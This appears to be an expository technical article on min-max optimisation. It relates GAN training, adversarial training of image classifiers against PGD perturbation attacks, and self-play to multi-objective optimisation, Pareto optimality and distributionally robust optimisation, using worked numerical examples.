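# Adversarial training as multi-objective optimisation, and its relation to GAN training and self-play

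## What are GANs, adversarial training and self-play, and what do they share?

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), adversarial training and self-play are three machine-learning methods that train a model against an opponent that changes in response to the model. GANs learn to generate data such as images. Adversarial training makes classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, harder to fool. Self-play produces agents for competitive games such as chess, Go and poker. In all three, the model is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower a loss, which measures how badly the network performs.

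Most machine learning minimises a fixed loss. The textbook *Theory of Deep Learning*, in its chapter *The Minimax Principle II*, contrasts generative models that do this, such as diffusion models and large language models, with GAN training, in which two networks play a game. When the opponent also learns, a model's score depends on which opponent it faces, so it is no longer obvious what makes one model better than another. One answer is to treat every possible opponent as a separate objective. That would make these methods part of multi-objective optimisation, the study of problems where the goal is to do well on several measures at once.

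In *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) assume that adversarial training is "a special case of multiobjective optimization" and list GANs and self-play among its best-known applications. They use "adversarial training" for the whole family of methods. Research on attacks against classifiers uses the term more narrowly, to mean training on inputs altered to raise the classifier's loss. Adversarial training is a third method alongside GANs and self-play only in this narrower sense.

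### The min-max problem

All three methods have a mathematical form in common:

$$\min_{x\in X}\ \max_{y\in Y}\ f(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is whatever the first player controls, usually the parameters of a network, and $X$ is the set of values it may take. The opponent chooses $y$ from the set $Y$. The function $f$ returns one number, which is the first player's loss and the opponent's gain. The inner maximum is the largest loss the opponent can cause in reply to a given $x$, and the outer minimum is over the first player's choices of $x$, to make that loss as small as possible.

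Suppose one player chooses $x$ to minimise $f(x,y)=(x-y)^2$ and an opponent chooses $y$ to maximise it, where both numbers lie between 0 and 1. If $x$ is chosen first, the opponent replies with the end of the interval farther from $x$, so the best choice is $x=1/2$, with a loss of 1/4. If the opponent has to choose first, the other player copies $y$ and the loss is 0. Moving second can never hurt, so the max-min value is always at most the min-max value, and here it is 0 rather than 1/4. The order of play is therefore part of the problem's definition. In *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) stress that the standard formulations of GANs and adversarial training both have such an order. The first player picks a generator or a classifier, and the opponent replies knowing that choice.

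### Zero-sum games and equilibrium

A zero-sum game is one in which a player's gain always equals the other's loss, which is why a single function $f$ can describe it. Grosse (2022), in *Differentiable Games*, illustrates the idea with matching pennies. Two players each turn a penny secretly to heads or tails. If the coins match, the first player wins; if they differ, the second wins. With a stake of one penny, the first player's loss is:

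| | Second player: heads | Second player: tails |
|---|---|---|
| First player: heads | −1 | +1 |
| First player: tails | +1 | −1 |

A best response is the option that does best against a given opponent. Against heads, the first player's best response is heads and the second player's is tails. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one player can always gain by turning the coin over.

Mixed strategies remove the difficulty. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's options, so let $x$ now be the probability that the first player shows heads and $y$ the probability that the second does. The first player's average loss is then $f(x,y)=-(1-2x)(1-2y)$. At $x=y=1/2$ neither player can shift the average by changing alone, and that makes the pair a Nash equilibrium. In symbols, $(x^*,y^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every $x$ and $y$,

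$$f(x^*,y)\ \le\ f(x^*,y^*)\ \le\ f(x,y^*).$$

The left inequality means that the opponent cannot raise the loss, and the right inequality means that the first player cannot lower it. In a zero-sum game, this equilibrium is also called a saddle point.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options has such an equilibrium once the players may mix. Daskalakis, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *Game-theoretic View on GAN Dynamics*, state the more general minimax theorem. If $X$ and $Y$ are compact and convex, and $f$ is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, then

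$$\min_{x\in X}\max_{y\in Y} f(x,y)=\max_{y\in Y}\min_{x\in X} f(x,y).$$

A compact set here is one that is bounded and includes its edges, and a convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points. Convexity of $f$ in $x$ means that the loss at the average of two values of $x$ is never more than the average of their losses, and concavity in $y$ means that the loss at the average of two values of $y$ is never less. Under these conditions, the order of play does not affect the result, which is called the value of the game and which each player can secure whatever the other does. Matching pennies meets the conditions because its $f$ is linear in each probability, but the squared distance does not because it is convex in $y$, not concave. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same equality for two policies, the rules by which agents choose their actions, with the expected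 payoff in place of $f$.

### The GAN objective

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up a game between a generator $G$ and a discriminator $D$. The generator turns random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$, for instance an image. The discriminator takes an image $u$ and returns its estimate of the probability that $u$ came from the real data. The objective is

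$$\min_G\max_D\ V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(u)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, taken first over real images and then over noise. The first player controls the generator's weights and the opponent controls the discriminator's. $V$ rises when $D$ gives real images high probabilities and generated ones low probabilities. The generator has no influence on the first term and can lower $V$ only by producing samples that $D$ rates as real.

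For a fixed generator, an image with density $a$ under the real distribution and $b$ under the generator's distribution contributes $a\log D+b\log(1-D)$ to $V$. The best discriminator maximises this by outputting $D=a/(a+b)$. With that discriminator, $V$ equals $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best when its distribution equals that of the data, and $D$ is then 1/2 for every image.

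Goodfellow and colleagues alternated between $k$ gradient steps on the discriminator (one, in their experiments) and one step on the generator. Finding the ideal discriminator for each new generator would have taken too much computation, and on a finite dataset the discriminator would have overfitted. Both networks keep their weights from one round to the next, and the discriminator stays near its best response only while the generator changes slowly. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) presents the zero-sum version as mostly a convenience for theory. Practical GANs usually give the generator a somewhat different loss, so they are not exactly zero-sum.

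### The adversarial training objective

Changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier err. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network that read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 99.2% accuracy, and a one-step attack on the images cut that to 6.4%. Their remedy was to train against the attack:

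$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(u,c)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ L(\theta,\,u+\delta,\,c)\Big]$$

The first player controls $\theta$, the classifier's weights, and $L$ is the classifier's loss. Each training example, drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, consists of an input $u$ and its correct label $c$. The opponent controls $\delta$, a perturbation added to the input. The set $S$ contains the permitted perturbations, which change no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues used $\varepsilon=0.3$ for MNIST, where brightness runs from 0 to 1, and $\varepsilon=8$ for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs with pixel values from 0 to 255. The limit keeps the task meaningful, because an opponent free to change each MNIST pixel by more than 0.5 could turn every digit into the same grey square.

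The maximum is inside the average, so the opponent chooses a separate perturbation for each example, using projected gradient descent. The search starts at a random point within the limit and takes small steps that raise the loss, moving back inside the limit whenever a step leaves it. It takes 40 steps for MNIST and 7 for CIFAR10. The classifier then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images. The opponent carries nothing over to later searches, so when the same example comes up again, a new search starts from a new random point.

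### The self-play objective

Self-play, in the definition of Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, is an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, supply the formal setting. Let $v$ and $w$ be the weights of two agents from the same set $W$, and let $\phi(v,w)$ be positive if $v$ wins, negative if $v$ loses and zero for a tie. The game is symmetric and zero-sum if

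$$\phi(v,w)=-\phi(w,v).$$

In a game without draws, one such payoff is the probability that $v$ beats $w$, minus one half. The score in rock-paper-scissors is another, since rock gets +1 against scissors and scissors gets −1 against rock. An agent always ties with its own copy, because $\phi(v,v)$ equals its own negative and so must be zero. The aim is to find the agent whose worst opponent beats it by the least, which can be written as the min-max problem $\min_v\max_w\phi(w,v)$.

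In self-play, the algorithm freezes a copy of the current agent, trains the agent until it does better against that copy, then copies the improved agent and repeats the process. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the frozen opponent as part of the environment, so methods for training a single agent apply unchanged. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through self-play. In the simplest version, each copy is used for one round, but some systems also reuse old copies. OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, spent 80% of its training games on the latest parameters and 20% on past versions. The reason, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), is that an agent that needs to beat only its immediate predecessor can forget how to handle a wider range of opponents. Unlike a GAN's generator and discriminator, which do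 different jobs, the two sides in self-play make the same kind of choice.

How long an opponent is kept affects how well it approximates the inner maximum. Adversarial training approximates that maximum anew for each example. GAN training tracks it with a discriminator that may lag behind. Plain self-play does not search for it. The agent plays its current copy, which ties with it by construction, even though $W$ may contain an opponent that beats the agent soundly.

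### Why the minimax theorem does not cover neural networks

Gidel and colleagues identify two conditions of the theorem that GANs violate. First, the set of possible weights is unbounded and so not compact, though capping the weights easily fixes this. The more fundamental problem is that $V$ is not convex in the generator's weights or concave in the discriminator's, because of the way networks turn weights into behaviour. If the players could choose the function $D$ and the generated distribution directly, $V$ would be concave in $D$ and linear in the distribution, as the theorem requires. But the average of two discriminators' outputs may be a function that no single network of the same size can compute, so the set of available functions is not convex either. In adversarial training, likewise, the classifier's problem is non-convex and the attack's is non-concave.

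Where the theorem doesn't apply, a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies may not exist. Jin and colleagues give the example $f(x,y)=\sin(x+y)$. The first player can always bring $f$ down to −1 by changing $x$, and the opponent can always bring it up to +1 by changing $y$, so at least one of them can gain by moving. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) shows that GANs can lack an equilibrium too. In its example, the data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation above 1, and a linear generator receives noise with a standard deviation of 1 that it is not allowed to stretch. The original GAN game then has no Nash equilibrium when the discriminator is unrestricted. One does exist if the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly. The min-max problem can have a solution even when there is no Nash equilibrium, and Jin and colleagues note that it always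 has one if $f$ is continuous and both sets are compact.

### Gradient descent-ascent

For networks of realistic size, practitioners look for a solution by following gradients. The gradient $\nabla_x f$ is the direction in which $f$ rises fastest as $x$ changes. Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) moves $x$ against its gradient and $y$ along its own:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\,\nabla_x f(x_t,y_t),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta\,\nabla_y f(x_t,y_t)$$

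The step size $\eta$ is a small positive number. These updates are simultaneous because both use the old pair $(x_t,y_t)$. In the alternating version, one player updates first and the other computes its gradient using the updated value. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their networks this way.

In matching pennies the gradients are $\nabla_x f=2(1-2y)$ and $\nabla_y f=2(1-2x)$. If the players start at $x=0.6$ and $y=0.5$ with $\eta=0.1$, the first player's gradient is zero, so $x$ stays at 0.6. The second player's gradient is −0.4, so $y$ falls to 0.46. The second player profits from mismatches, so showing heads less often helps when the first player shows it more often than tails. But the step increases the pair's distance from the equilibrium from 0.100 to about 0.108, an early sign that GDA can circle a solution instead of reaching it.

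### Pareto optimality

A solution is Pareto optimal when no other solution improves one objective without worsening another. For example, if classifier A makes 2 errors on one test and 8 on a second, B makes 5 on each, and C makes 6 on each, then A and B are Pareto optimal. C is not, because B makes fewer errors on both tests.

This vocabulary applies to games to the extent that opponents can serve as objectives. For self-play, Balduzzi and colleagues explain that fixing an opponent $w$ makes $\phi(v,w)$ an ordinary objective for $v$. They also note that in standard multi-objective optimisation the objectives are known from the start, whereas a method that learns by playing has to produce its objectives as well as optimise them.

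## In what sense is a min-max problem a multi-objective problem?

Gidel and colleagues state that adversarial training is a special case of multi-objective optimisation, which can mean either that each possible opponent defines an objective for the first player or that the two players' losses are the objectives. The first reading is mathematically sound and explains much of what min-max training can achieve, but the second is not useful in a zero-sum game.

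### Every opponent as an objective

Suppose the opponent has $m$ options $y_1, \dots, y_m$, and let $f_i(x) = f(x, y_i)$ be the first player's loss against option $i$. The first player then has $m$ losses to minimise, and usually no single $x$ minimises them all. Scalarisation combines the losses into one number. Linear scalarisation takes a weighted average, with weights that the user fixes in advance. Worst-case scalarisation takes the largest loss, and minimising that is exactly the min-max problem.

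Specialists know the worst-case version as Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff) scalarisation. Its general form, in the notation of this section, appears in Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*:

$$\min_x\ \max_i\ r_i\,\big(f_i(x)-z_i\big)$$

The user sets the preferences $r_i$, and $z_i$ is a reference value at or just below the minimum of loss $i$. A plain min-max problem is the case where all preferences are equal and every $z_i$ is zero.

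The largest loss is also the largest weighted average of the losses:

$$\max_i f_i(x)=\max_{w\in\Delta}\ \sum_i w_i f_i(x)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers being averaged, and it equals that number when all the weight is on it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Online Mirror Descent for Tchebycheff Scalarization in Multi-Objective Learning*, use this identity to rewrite worst-case scalarisation as a zero-sum game between $x$ and $w$. The weights form a probability distribution over the opponents, so $w$ is the opponent's mixed strategy. The two scalarisations therefore differ in whether the user sets the weights before training or an adversary sets them in response to $x$.

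### A worked example with two losses

The loss $f_1(x)=x^2$ is lowest at $x=0$, and $f_2(x)=4(x-3)^2$ is lowest at $x=3$. Below 0, a small increase in $x$ lowers both losses, and above 3, a small decrease lowers both. Between 0 and 3, any move that lowers one loss raises the other, so every point in $[0,3]$ is Pareto optimal.

| $x$ | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Larger loss | How to arrive there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
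| 0 | 0 | 36 | 36 | minimise $f_1$ alone |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | minimise the larger loss |
| 2.4 | 5.76 | 1.44 | 5.76 | minimise the equally weighted average |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | minimise $f_2$ alone |

Weighting the two losses equally gives $x=2.4$, where their slopes, $2x$ and $8(x-3)$, cancel. The larger loss is smallest at $x=2$, where both equal 4, because decreasing $x$ from there raises $f_2$ and increasing it raises $f_1$.

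At equilibrium, the opponent's weights must make $x=2$ minimise the weighted average, or the first player would move away. The slopes of $f_1$ and $f_2$ at that point are 4 and −8, which cancel if the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The opponent has no reason to change these weights, since both losses are 4 and every weighting gives an average of 4, so $x=2$ and these weights form a saddle point. If the opponent had committed to equal weights, the first player would have chosen $x=2.4$, for an average loss of 3.6. Although the two losses are equal at $x=2$, $f_1$ gets the larger weight because it is flatter there and needs more weight to balance the slope of $f_2$.

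The worst-case solution depends on how the losses are measured. Adding 10 to $f_2$ everywhere leaves the equally weighted solution at 2.4 but moves the worst-case solution to $x=3$, where the losses are 9 and 10 and the opponent puts all its weight on $f_2$. Subtracting each loss's own minimum, as the $z_i$ do, would remove this effect. A plain min-max problem does not include this subtraction, so one opponent that inflicts a high loss at every $x$ can determine the solution by itself.

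### When a worst-case solution is Pareto optimal

A solution is weakly Pareto optimal if no other solution improves every objective. Worst-case solutions always have this property, since lowering every loss would also lower the largest. But they need not be fully Pareto optimal, because another solution may improve some objectives without worsening any. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, examines this difference for an agent that makes a sequence of decisions without knowing which of several models describes its environment, and that tries to maximise its lowest return over the models. In one example with two models, the best guaranteed return is 1. One policy earns 1 in both models, while another earns 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Both are worst-case optimal, but the second policy dominates the first.

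Grand-Clément proves that if the set of achievable returns is compact, at least one worst-case solution is Pareto optimal, namely the one with the highest total return. Lin and colleagues note that if there is only one worst-case solution, it is Pareto optimal. Other worst-case solutions can fail to be Pareto optimal because some objectives may get zero weight. In the two-model example, the opponent's equilibrium strategy puts all its weight on the first model, so the agent gets no reward for doing well in the second. When the weights are fixed and all positive, maximising the weighted average always gives a Pareto optimal solution, because improving one objective without worsening another would raise the average. In games, an agent that is safe against the strongest opponent can therefore still score less than it could against weaker ones.

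Worst-case scalarisation is better than weighted averaging at reaching the whole range of trade-offs. Lin and colleagues cite a classical theorem that a solution is weakly Pareto optimal if and only if it solves the Chebyshev problem for some preferences. In the worked example, preferences of 1/5 and 4/5 make $x=2.4$ the worst-case solution. Some Pareto optimal solutions, however, do not minimise any weighted average. If three classifiers have error counts of (2, 8), (8, 2) and (6, 6) on two tests, all three are Pareto optimal and the third has the best worst case. No weights select the third, because its average is always 6 and one of the others always has an average of 5 or less.

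A coin toss between the first two classifiers would give 5 expected errors on each test and beat the third on both. Allowing such mixtures makes the set of achievable expected losses convex, so each Pareto optimal point can be reached by minimising a weighted sum of the losses with some choice of fixed weights. Grand-Clément shows that policies that remember past states and actions can always imitate such a mixture, but policies that react only to the current state sometimes cannot. A single neural network often cannot either, because the functions it can compute do not form a convex set.

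Park, Vlaski and Hanzo (2025), in *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization*, prove that a weakly Pareto optimal solution with equal (weighted) losses solves the min-max problem. If another solution had a smaller maximum, it would be better on every loss, which weak Pareto optimality rules out. The argument needs both conditions, because losses can also be equal at a poor solution. In the worked example, they are equal at $x=6$, where each is 36. A Pareto optimal solution with equal losses may also not exist. When $f_2$ is 10 higher, no Pareto optimal $x$ makes the losses equal. The nearest point that does is $x \approx 3.18$, where both losses are about 10.1, higher than the 9 and 10 at $x=3$.

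### Why Pareto optimality alone is too weak for games

With two losses, Pareto optimality rules out most values of $x$, but with a rich set of opponents it may rule out nothing. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock scores 0 against rock, −1 against paper and +1 against scissors. These scores sum to zero, as they do for every strategy, pure or mixed. A higher score against one option therefore means a lower score against another, so every strategy is Pareto optimal, even always playing rock. Maximising the worst-case score selects only the equal mixture, which never scores below 0 on average.

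The original GAN objective behaves in the same way if the discriminator can be any function. If two generators have different distributions, some set of images is more probable under the first, and the remaining images are more probable under the second. A discriminator that rates only the first set as real favours the first generator, and one that rates only the rest as real favours the second. Neither generator dominates the other, even if one produces poor images. The data distribution is the solution because the objective judges each generator by its worst case over discriminators, not because of Pareto optimality.

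Treating a min-max problem as multi-objective is most informative when different opponents rank players in mostly the same order. In a transitive game, where a single rating decides who wins, the rankings are identical and the many objectives reduce to one.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

The closest match between min-max training and multi-objective optimisation is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model for the least favourable data distribution in a given set. Group DRO is the simplest case. In the definition of *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026), it minimises the largest average loss over a list of groups in the data:

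$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)$$

The loss on each group is an objective, and the opponent chooses how much each group counts. Liu and colleagues point out that group DRO and several methods for fairness across users or tasks are all Chebyshev scalarisation with equal preferences, although they arose in different fields.

Well-chosen fixed weights can sometimes replace the opponent. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) shows that if the losses are convex in the parameters, and the sets of parameters and distributions are convex and compact, then the min-max solution is among the minimisers of the expected loss under some fixed distribution. In the worked example, that distribution has weights 2/3 and 1/3. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. The paper constructs two losses on an interval for which the best achievable worst case is 0.6, but every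 choice of fixed weights leads to a solution with a worst case of 1.0. Even where suitable weights exist, finding them requires solving the min-max problem first.

The experiments compared ordinary training on the average loss, training with small groups weighted up in inverse proportion to their size, and group DRO. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs, with groups formed by the type of bird and the background. CelebA contains celebrities' faces, and MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences whose logical relation the model has to identify. Accuracy on the worst group of test data was as follows:

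| Dataset | Ordinary training | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Fixed weights gave most of the benefit on the image datasets but none on MultiNLI. Group DRO lowered average accuracy, for example from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds.

These gains depended on the objectives being in conflict. Large networks with standard settings fitted nearly every training example, so the loss was close to zero on every group. On CelebA, group DRO and ordinary training then had the same worst-group test accuracy, 41.1%. When one solution minimises all the losses, an opponent has no trade-off to exploit. Stronger regularisation stopped the networks from fitting every example, which brought the conflict back. With a heavy penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 37.8%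 for ordinary training and 86.7% for group DRO.

Adversarial training of classifiers combines the two scalarisations: it takes the worst case for each example, then averages over the examples with equal weights. The weights need not be equal. *Single-Solution Hypervolume Maximization and its use for Improving Generalization of Neural Networks* (Miranda and Von Zuben, 2016) treats every training example as an objective and gives example $i$ a weight proportional to $1/(\mu-l_i)$, where $l_i$ is its loss and $\mu$ is larger than every loss. A very large $\mu$ gives the ordinary average, while a $\mu$ just above the largest loss puts nearly all the weight on the worst example. On MNIST, without any attacks on the images, this weighting cut the classification error by 20% compared with the plain average.

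One can also keep the objectives separate and give each its own opponent. *From Dual Tracking to Clipping* (2026) does this for models with several tasks, giving each task its own worst-case distribution and still using a Pareto comparison between models. In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025) show that enlarging the set of distributions in DRO trades expected cost against the sensitivity of that cost to errors in the assumed distribution, and that the resulting solutions are close to Pareto optimal for these two objectives. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Distributionally Robust Optimization is a Multi-Objective Problem*. The analogous objectives in adversarial training are the losses on clean and attacked inputs.

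### Minimising the largest loss in practice

The obvious method, taking a gradient step on whichever loss is currently largest, works badly near the solution because the largest losses often tie there. In the worked example with a step size of 0.1, a run that starts at $x=2.1$ goes to 1.68, 2.74, 2.19 and 1.75, moving back and forth across 2. The slope jumps from about +4 to about −8 at the tie, so gradient descent with a fixed step size never settles. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) identifies the same jump as the point where its proof of steady improvement fails, and restores the guarantee by smoothing.

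Lin and colleagues smooth the maximum by replacing it with

$$\mu\log\sum_i e^{f_i(x)/\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is a positive number. This expression is never below the largest loss and exceeds it by at most $\mu\log m$. Its gradient is a weighted average of all the gradients, with weights proportional to $e^{f_i(x)/\mu}$. In game terms, the opponent now receives a bonus for spreading its bets, and $\mu$ sets the size of the bonus. For convex losses, the number of steps needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum drops from the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, where a small $\mu$ gives the strict worst case and a very large one approaches a weighted sum.

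Liu and colleagues instead have the opponent change its weights gradually. After each step, they multiply each weight $w_i$ by $e^{\eta f_i(x)}$ (with any preference included in $f_i$) and rescale the weights to sum to 1, so a loss has to stay high for several steps before it gets most of the weight. For convex losses, the gap to the optimum after $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log m/T}$, so increasing the number of objectives $m$ widens it only slightly. This guarantee applies to an average of the parameters along the run, not to the final parameters, and the plain average performed poorly in their experiments because it included many early, weak models. They address this with Pareto dominance, dropping every model that another model from the run dominates and giving its share of the average to the models that dominate it. In tests with image data divided among ten clients, training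 with the gradual weights was steadier than training on the largest loss alone, which oscillated and converged slowly.

Park and colleagues minimise the average loss subject to the constraint that all the losses are equal. Their method needs much less computation per step than earlier methods that search for equal losses, and if the losses are convex and the method converges, the result is a min-max solution. But it requires a Pareto optimal point with equal losses, and the example with $f_2$ raised by 10 has none.

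Most of these guarantees assume convexity. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) describes DRO theory as still largely confined to convex problems, and its own nonconvex result covers a single neuron.

### Pareto coevolution and the problem of missing opponents

The idea of treating each opponent as an objective is older than GANs. It comes from coevolution, a branch of evolutionary computation in which a population of candidate solutions evolves alongside a population of tests or opponents. In 2001, two groups proposed Pareto coevolution, which compares candidates by Pareto dominance over their results against the opponents instead of adding up those results.

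Most games have an enormous number of possible opponents, so the proposal would be useless if all of them had to serve as objectives. De Jong and Pollack proved in *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function* (2003) that a limited set is enough. For each ordered pair $(a,b)$ of $n$ candidates, the set includes one opponent that gives $a$ a better result than $b$, if such an opponent exists. The set contains at most $n^2$ opponents, and Pareto comparisons of the candidates over it give the same results as comparisons over all opponents. They also agree with comparisons on the underlying skills that the game measures, provided that one candidate is better than another at some skill exactly when some opponent gives it a better result.

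Often far fewer dimensions are enough. In Nim, players take turns to remove one or more matches from a single row, and whoever takes the last match wins. With one row of one match and another of three, only six first-player strategies and nine second-player strategies differ in their results. Some of the nine opponents beat everyone a weaker opponent beats, and more, so the stronger and weaker opponents can share an axis. Two axes built from five opponents are enough to recover each first-player strategy's result against all nine.

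Both results assume a fixed set of candidates. When training produces a new candidate, the existing opponents may not distinguish it from the others, and the search for tests has to start again. De Jong and Pollack's algorithm therefore alternates between searching for candidates and searching for tests. In preliminary experiments, they also found that accepting any non-dominated candidate could make the population worse over time, so they required a new candidate to dominate the one it replaced.

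Balduzzi and colleagues object to the multi-objective reading because of this need to generate objectives as well as optimise them. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the only opponents found so far are rock and paper, then paper dominates rock, scoring 1 and 0 against them where rock scores 0 and −1. A learner that trusts this comparison discards rock. Once scissors is found, neither dominates the other, because rock beats scissors and paper loses to it. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that an agent that looks dominated may always be part of a cycle that nobody has fully observed, and that without further assumptions, little can be inferred about the whole game from a finite population.

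The mathematics still holds despite this objection. The rules of a game fix the full set of opponents, and the min-max solution is the worst-case solution over that set even if nobody has listed them all. But we can't draw conclusions about the missing opponents from the ones we have. Group DRO avoids this problem because its groups are listed from the start. *Multi-objective training of Generative Adversarial Networks with multiple discriminators* (Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) treats each discriminator's loss as a separate objective. These discriminators can also be listed, but they change as they learn.

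### The two players' losses as objectives

The other way to find several objectives in a min-max problem is to treat each player's loss as an objective. The first player minimises $f(x,y)$ and the opponent minimises $-f(x,y)$. Every pair $(x,y)$ is then Pareto optimal, because the two losses always sum to zero and lowering one raises the other by the same amount.

The standard gradient method for several objectives fails in an equally clear way. It is the multiple gradient descent algorithm, which Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, brought to the training of deep networks on several tasks. At each step it computes the gradient of every objective and looks for the weighted average of them with the smallest length:

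$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\|\sum_i\alpha_i\nabla f_i(x)\Big\|^2,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

If the shortest weighted average of the gradients is not zero, a small enough step against it lowers every objective. For gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, the best weights are 4/5 and 1/5, and the average is $(0.8,0.4)$. To first order, a step against this vector lowers both objectives at the same rate, so the larger gradient does not dominate. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) explains that the algorithm in effect maximises the smallest improvement among the objectives. If the shortest average is zero, no direction improves every objective to first order, and the algorithm stops. Such a point is Pareto stationary, which is necessary for Pareto optimality but not sufficient when the objectives are non-convex.

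This method does not solve the min-max problem, although it also involves a worst case. It maximises the smallest improvement in each step, while worst-case scalarisation minimises the largest loss. With $f_1=x^2$ and $f_2=4(x-3)^2$, a run with small steps that begins above 3 approaches $x=3$, where the losses are 9 and 0, and one that begins below 0 approaches $x=0$, where the losses are 0 and 36. A run that begins between 0 and 3 does not move. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns for this reason that a Pareto solution can still be unacceptable on a task that matters.

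For the losses $f$ and $-f$, the gradients are $g$ and $-g$. Whenever $g$ is not zero, Sener and Koltun's formula for two objectives gives each gradient a weight of 1/2. The weighted average is then zero, so the algorithm stops at its starting point. Better versions of the algorithm cannot help, because they still converge to Pareto stationarity, and every point in a zero-sum game is already Pareto stationary. For example, an AI system proved in *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap* (2026) that multiple gradient descent on random batches of data converges faster than previously shown, but this is still convergence to Pareto stationarity.

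Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) does move, because it does not require a step to benefit both players. In the earlier matching-pennies example, multiple gradient descent would stop at the starting point, whereas the GDA step raises the first player's average loss from 0 to 0.016. The new pair of strategies is no better than the old one as a solution to a two-objective problem, but the step makes sense in a game because the second player gains from it and does not need the first player's consent.

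Multi-objective optimisation and games differ mainly in who controls the variables. Multi-objective optimisation assumes one decision-maker who controls all of them and weighs several aims, whereas each player in a game controls only its own parameters and treats the other's as given. The corresponding solution concept for a game is a Nash equilibrium, which can single out one pair of parameter settings even when every pair is Pareto optimal.

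Practical GANs make the game slightly non-zero-sum, which removes the exact cancellation but does not make Pareto optimality the right target. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection. This is also the one outcome that is worse for both players than mutual cooperation. Players who each follow their own gradient need not reach a Pareto optimal point, and an algorithm that steered them to one would be solving a different problem from finding an equilibrium.

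## Which objectives compete when a classifier is trained against attacks?

The competing objectives in adversarial training are the classifier's loss on clean inputs and its loss on attacked inputs. The classifier's and attacker's losses are not a useful pair, because in a zero-sum game one is the negative of the other. The attacker has no lasting goals or memory of its own, which also makes adversarial training more stable than GAN training or self-play.

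### One training step

With the classifier's weights fixed, projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks each image by repeating the step

$$u_{k+1}=\Pi\big(u_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_u L(\theta,u_k,c)\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel changes by the same amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. The projection $\Pi$ keeps every pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. On CIFAR10, where $\varepsilon=8$, Mądry and colleagues used $\alpha=2$, so seven steps can change a pixel by 14 units, nearly the full width of its permitted 16-unit range.

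The loss is not concave in the perturbation, so the search could stop at a poor local maximum. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different maxima, which lay in nearly perpendicular directions but had very similar losses. This suggests that gradient methods are unlikely to find a much stronger attack, though it does not rule one out.

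Training against attacks that take a single large step is a poor substitute for training against multi-step attacks. A wide CIFAR10 network trained against one-step attacks correctly classified 90.3% of clean images and 95.1% of images attacked in one step. But it classified 0.0% of images attacked with seven-step PGD correctly, because it had overfitted to a narrow set of perturbations.

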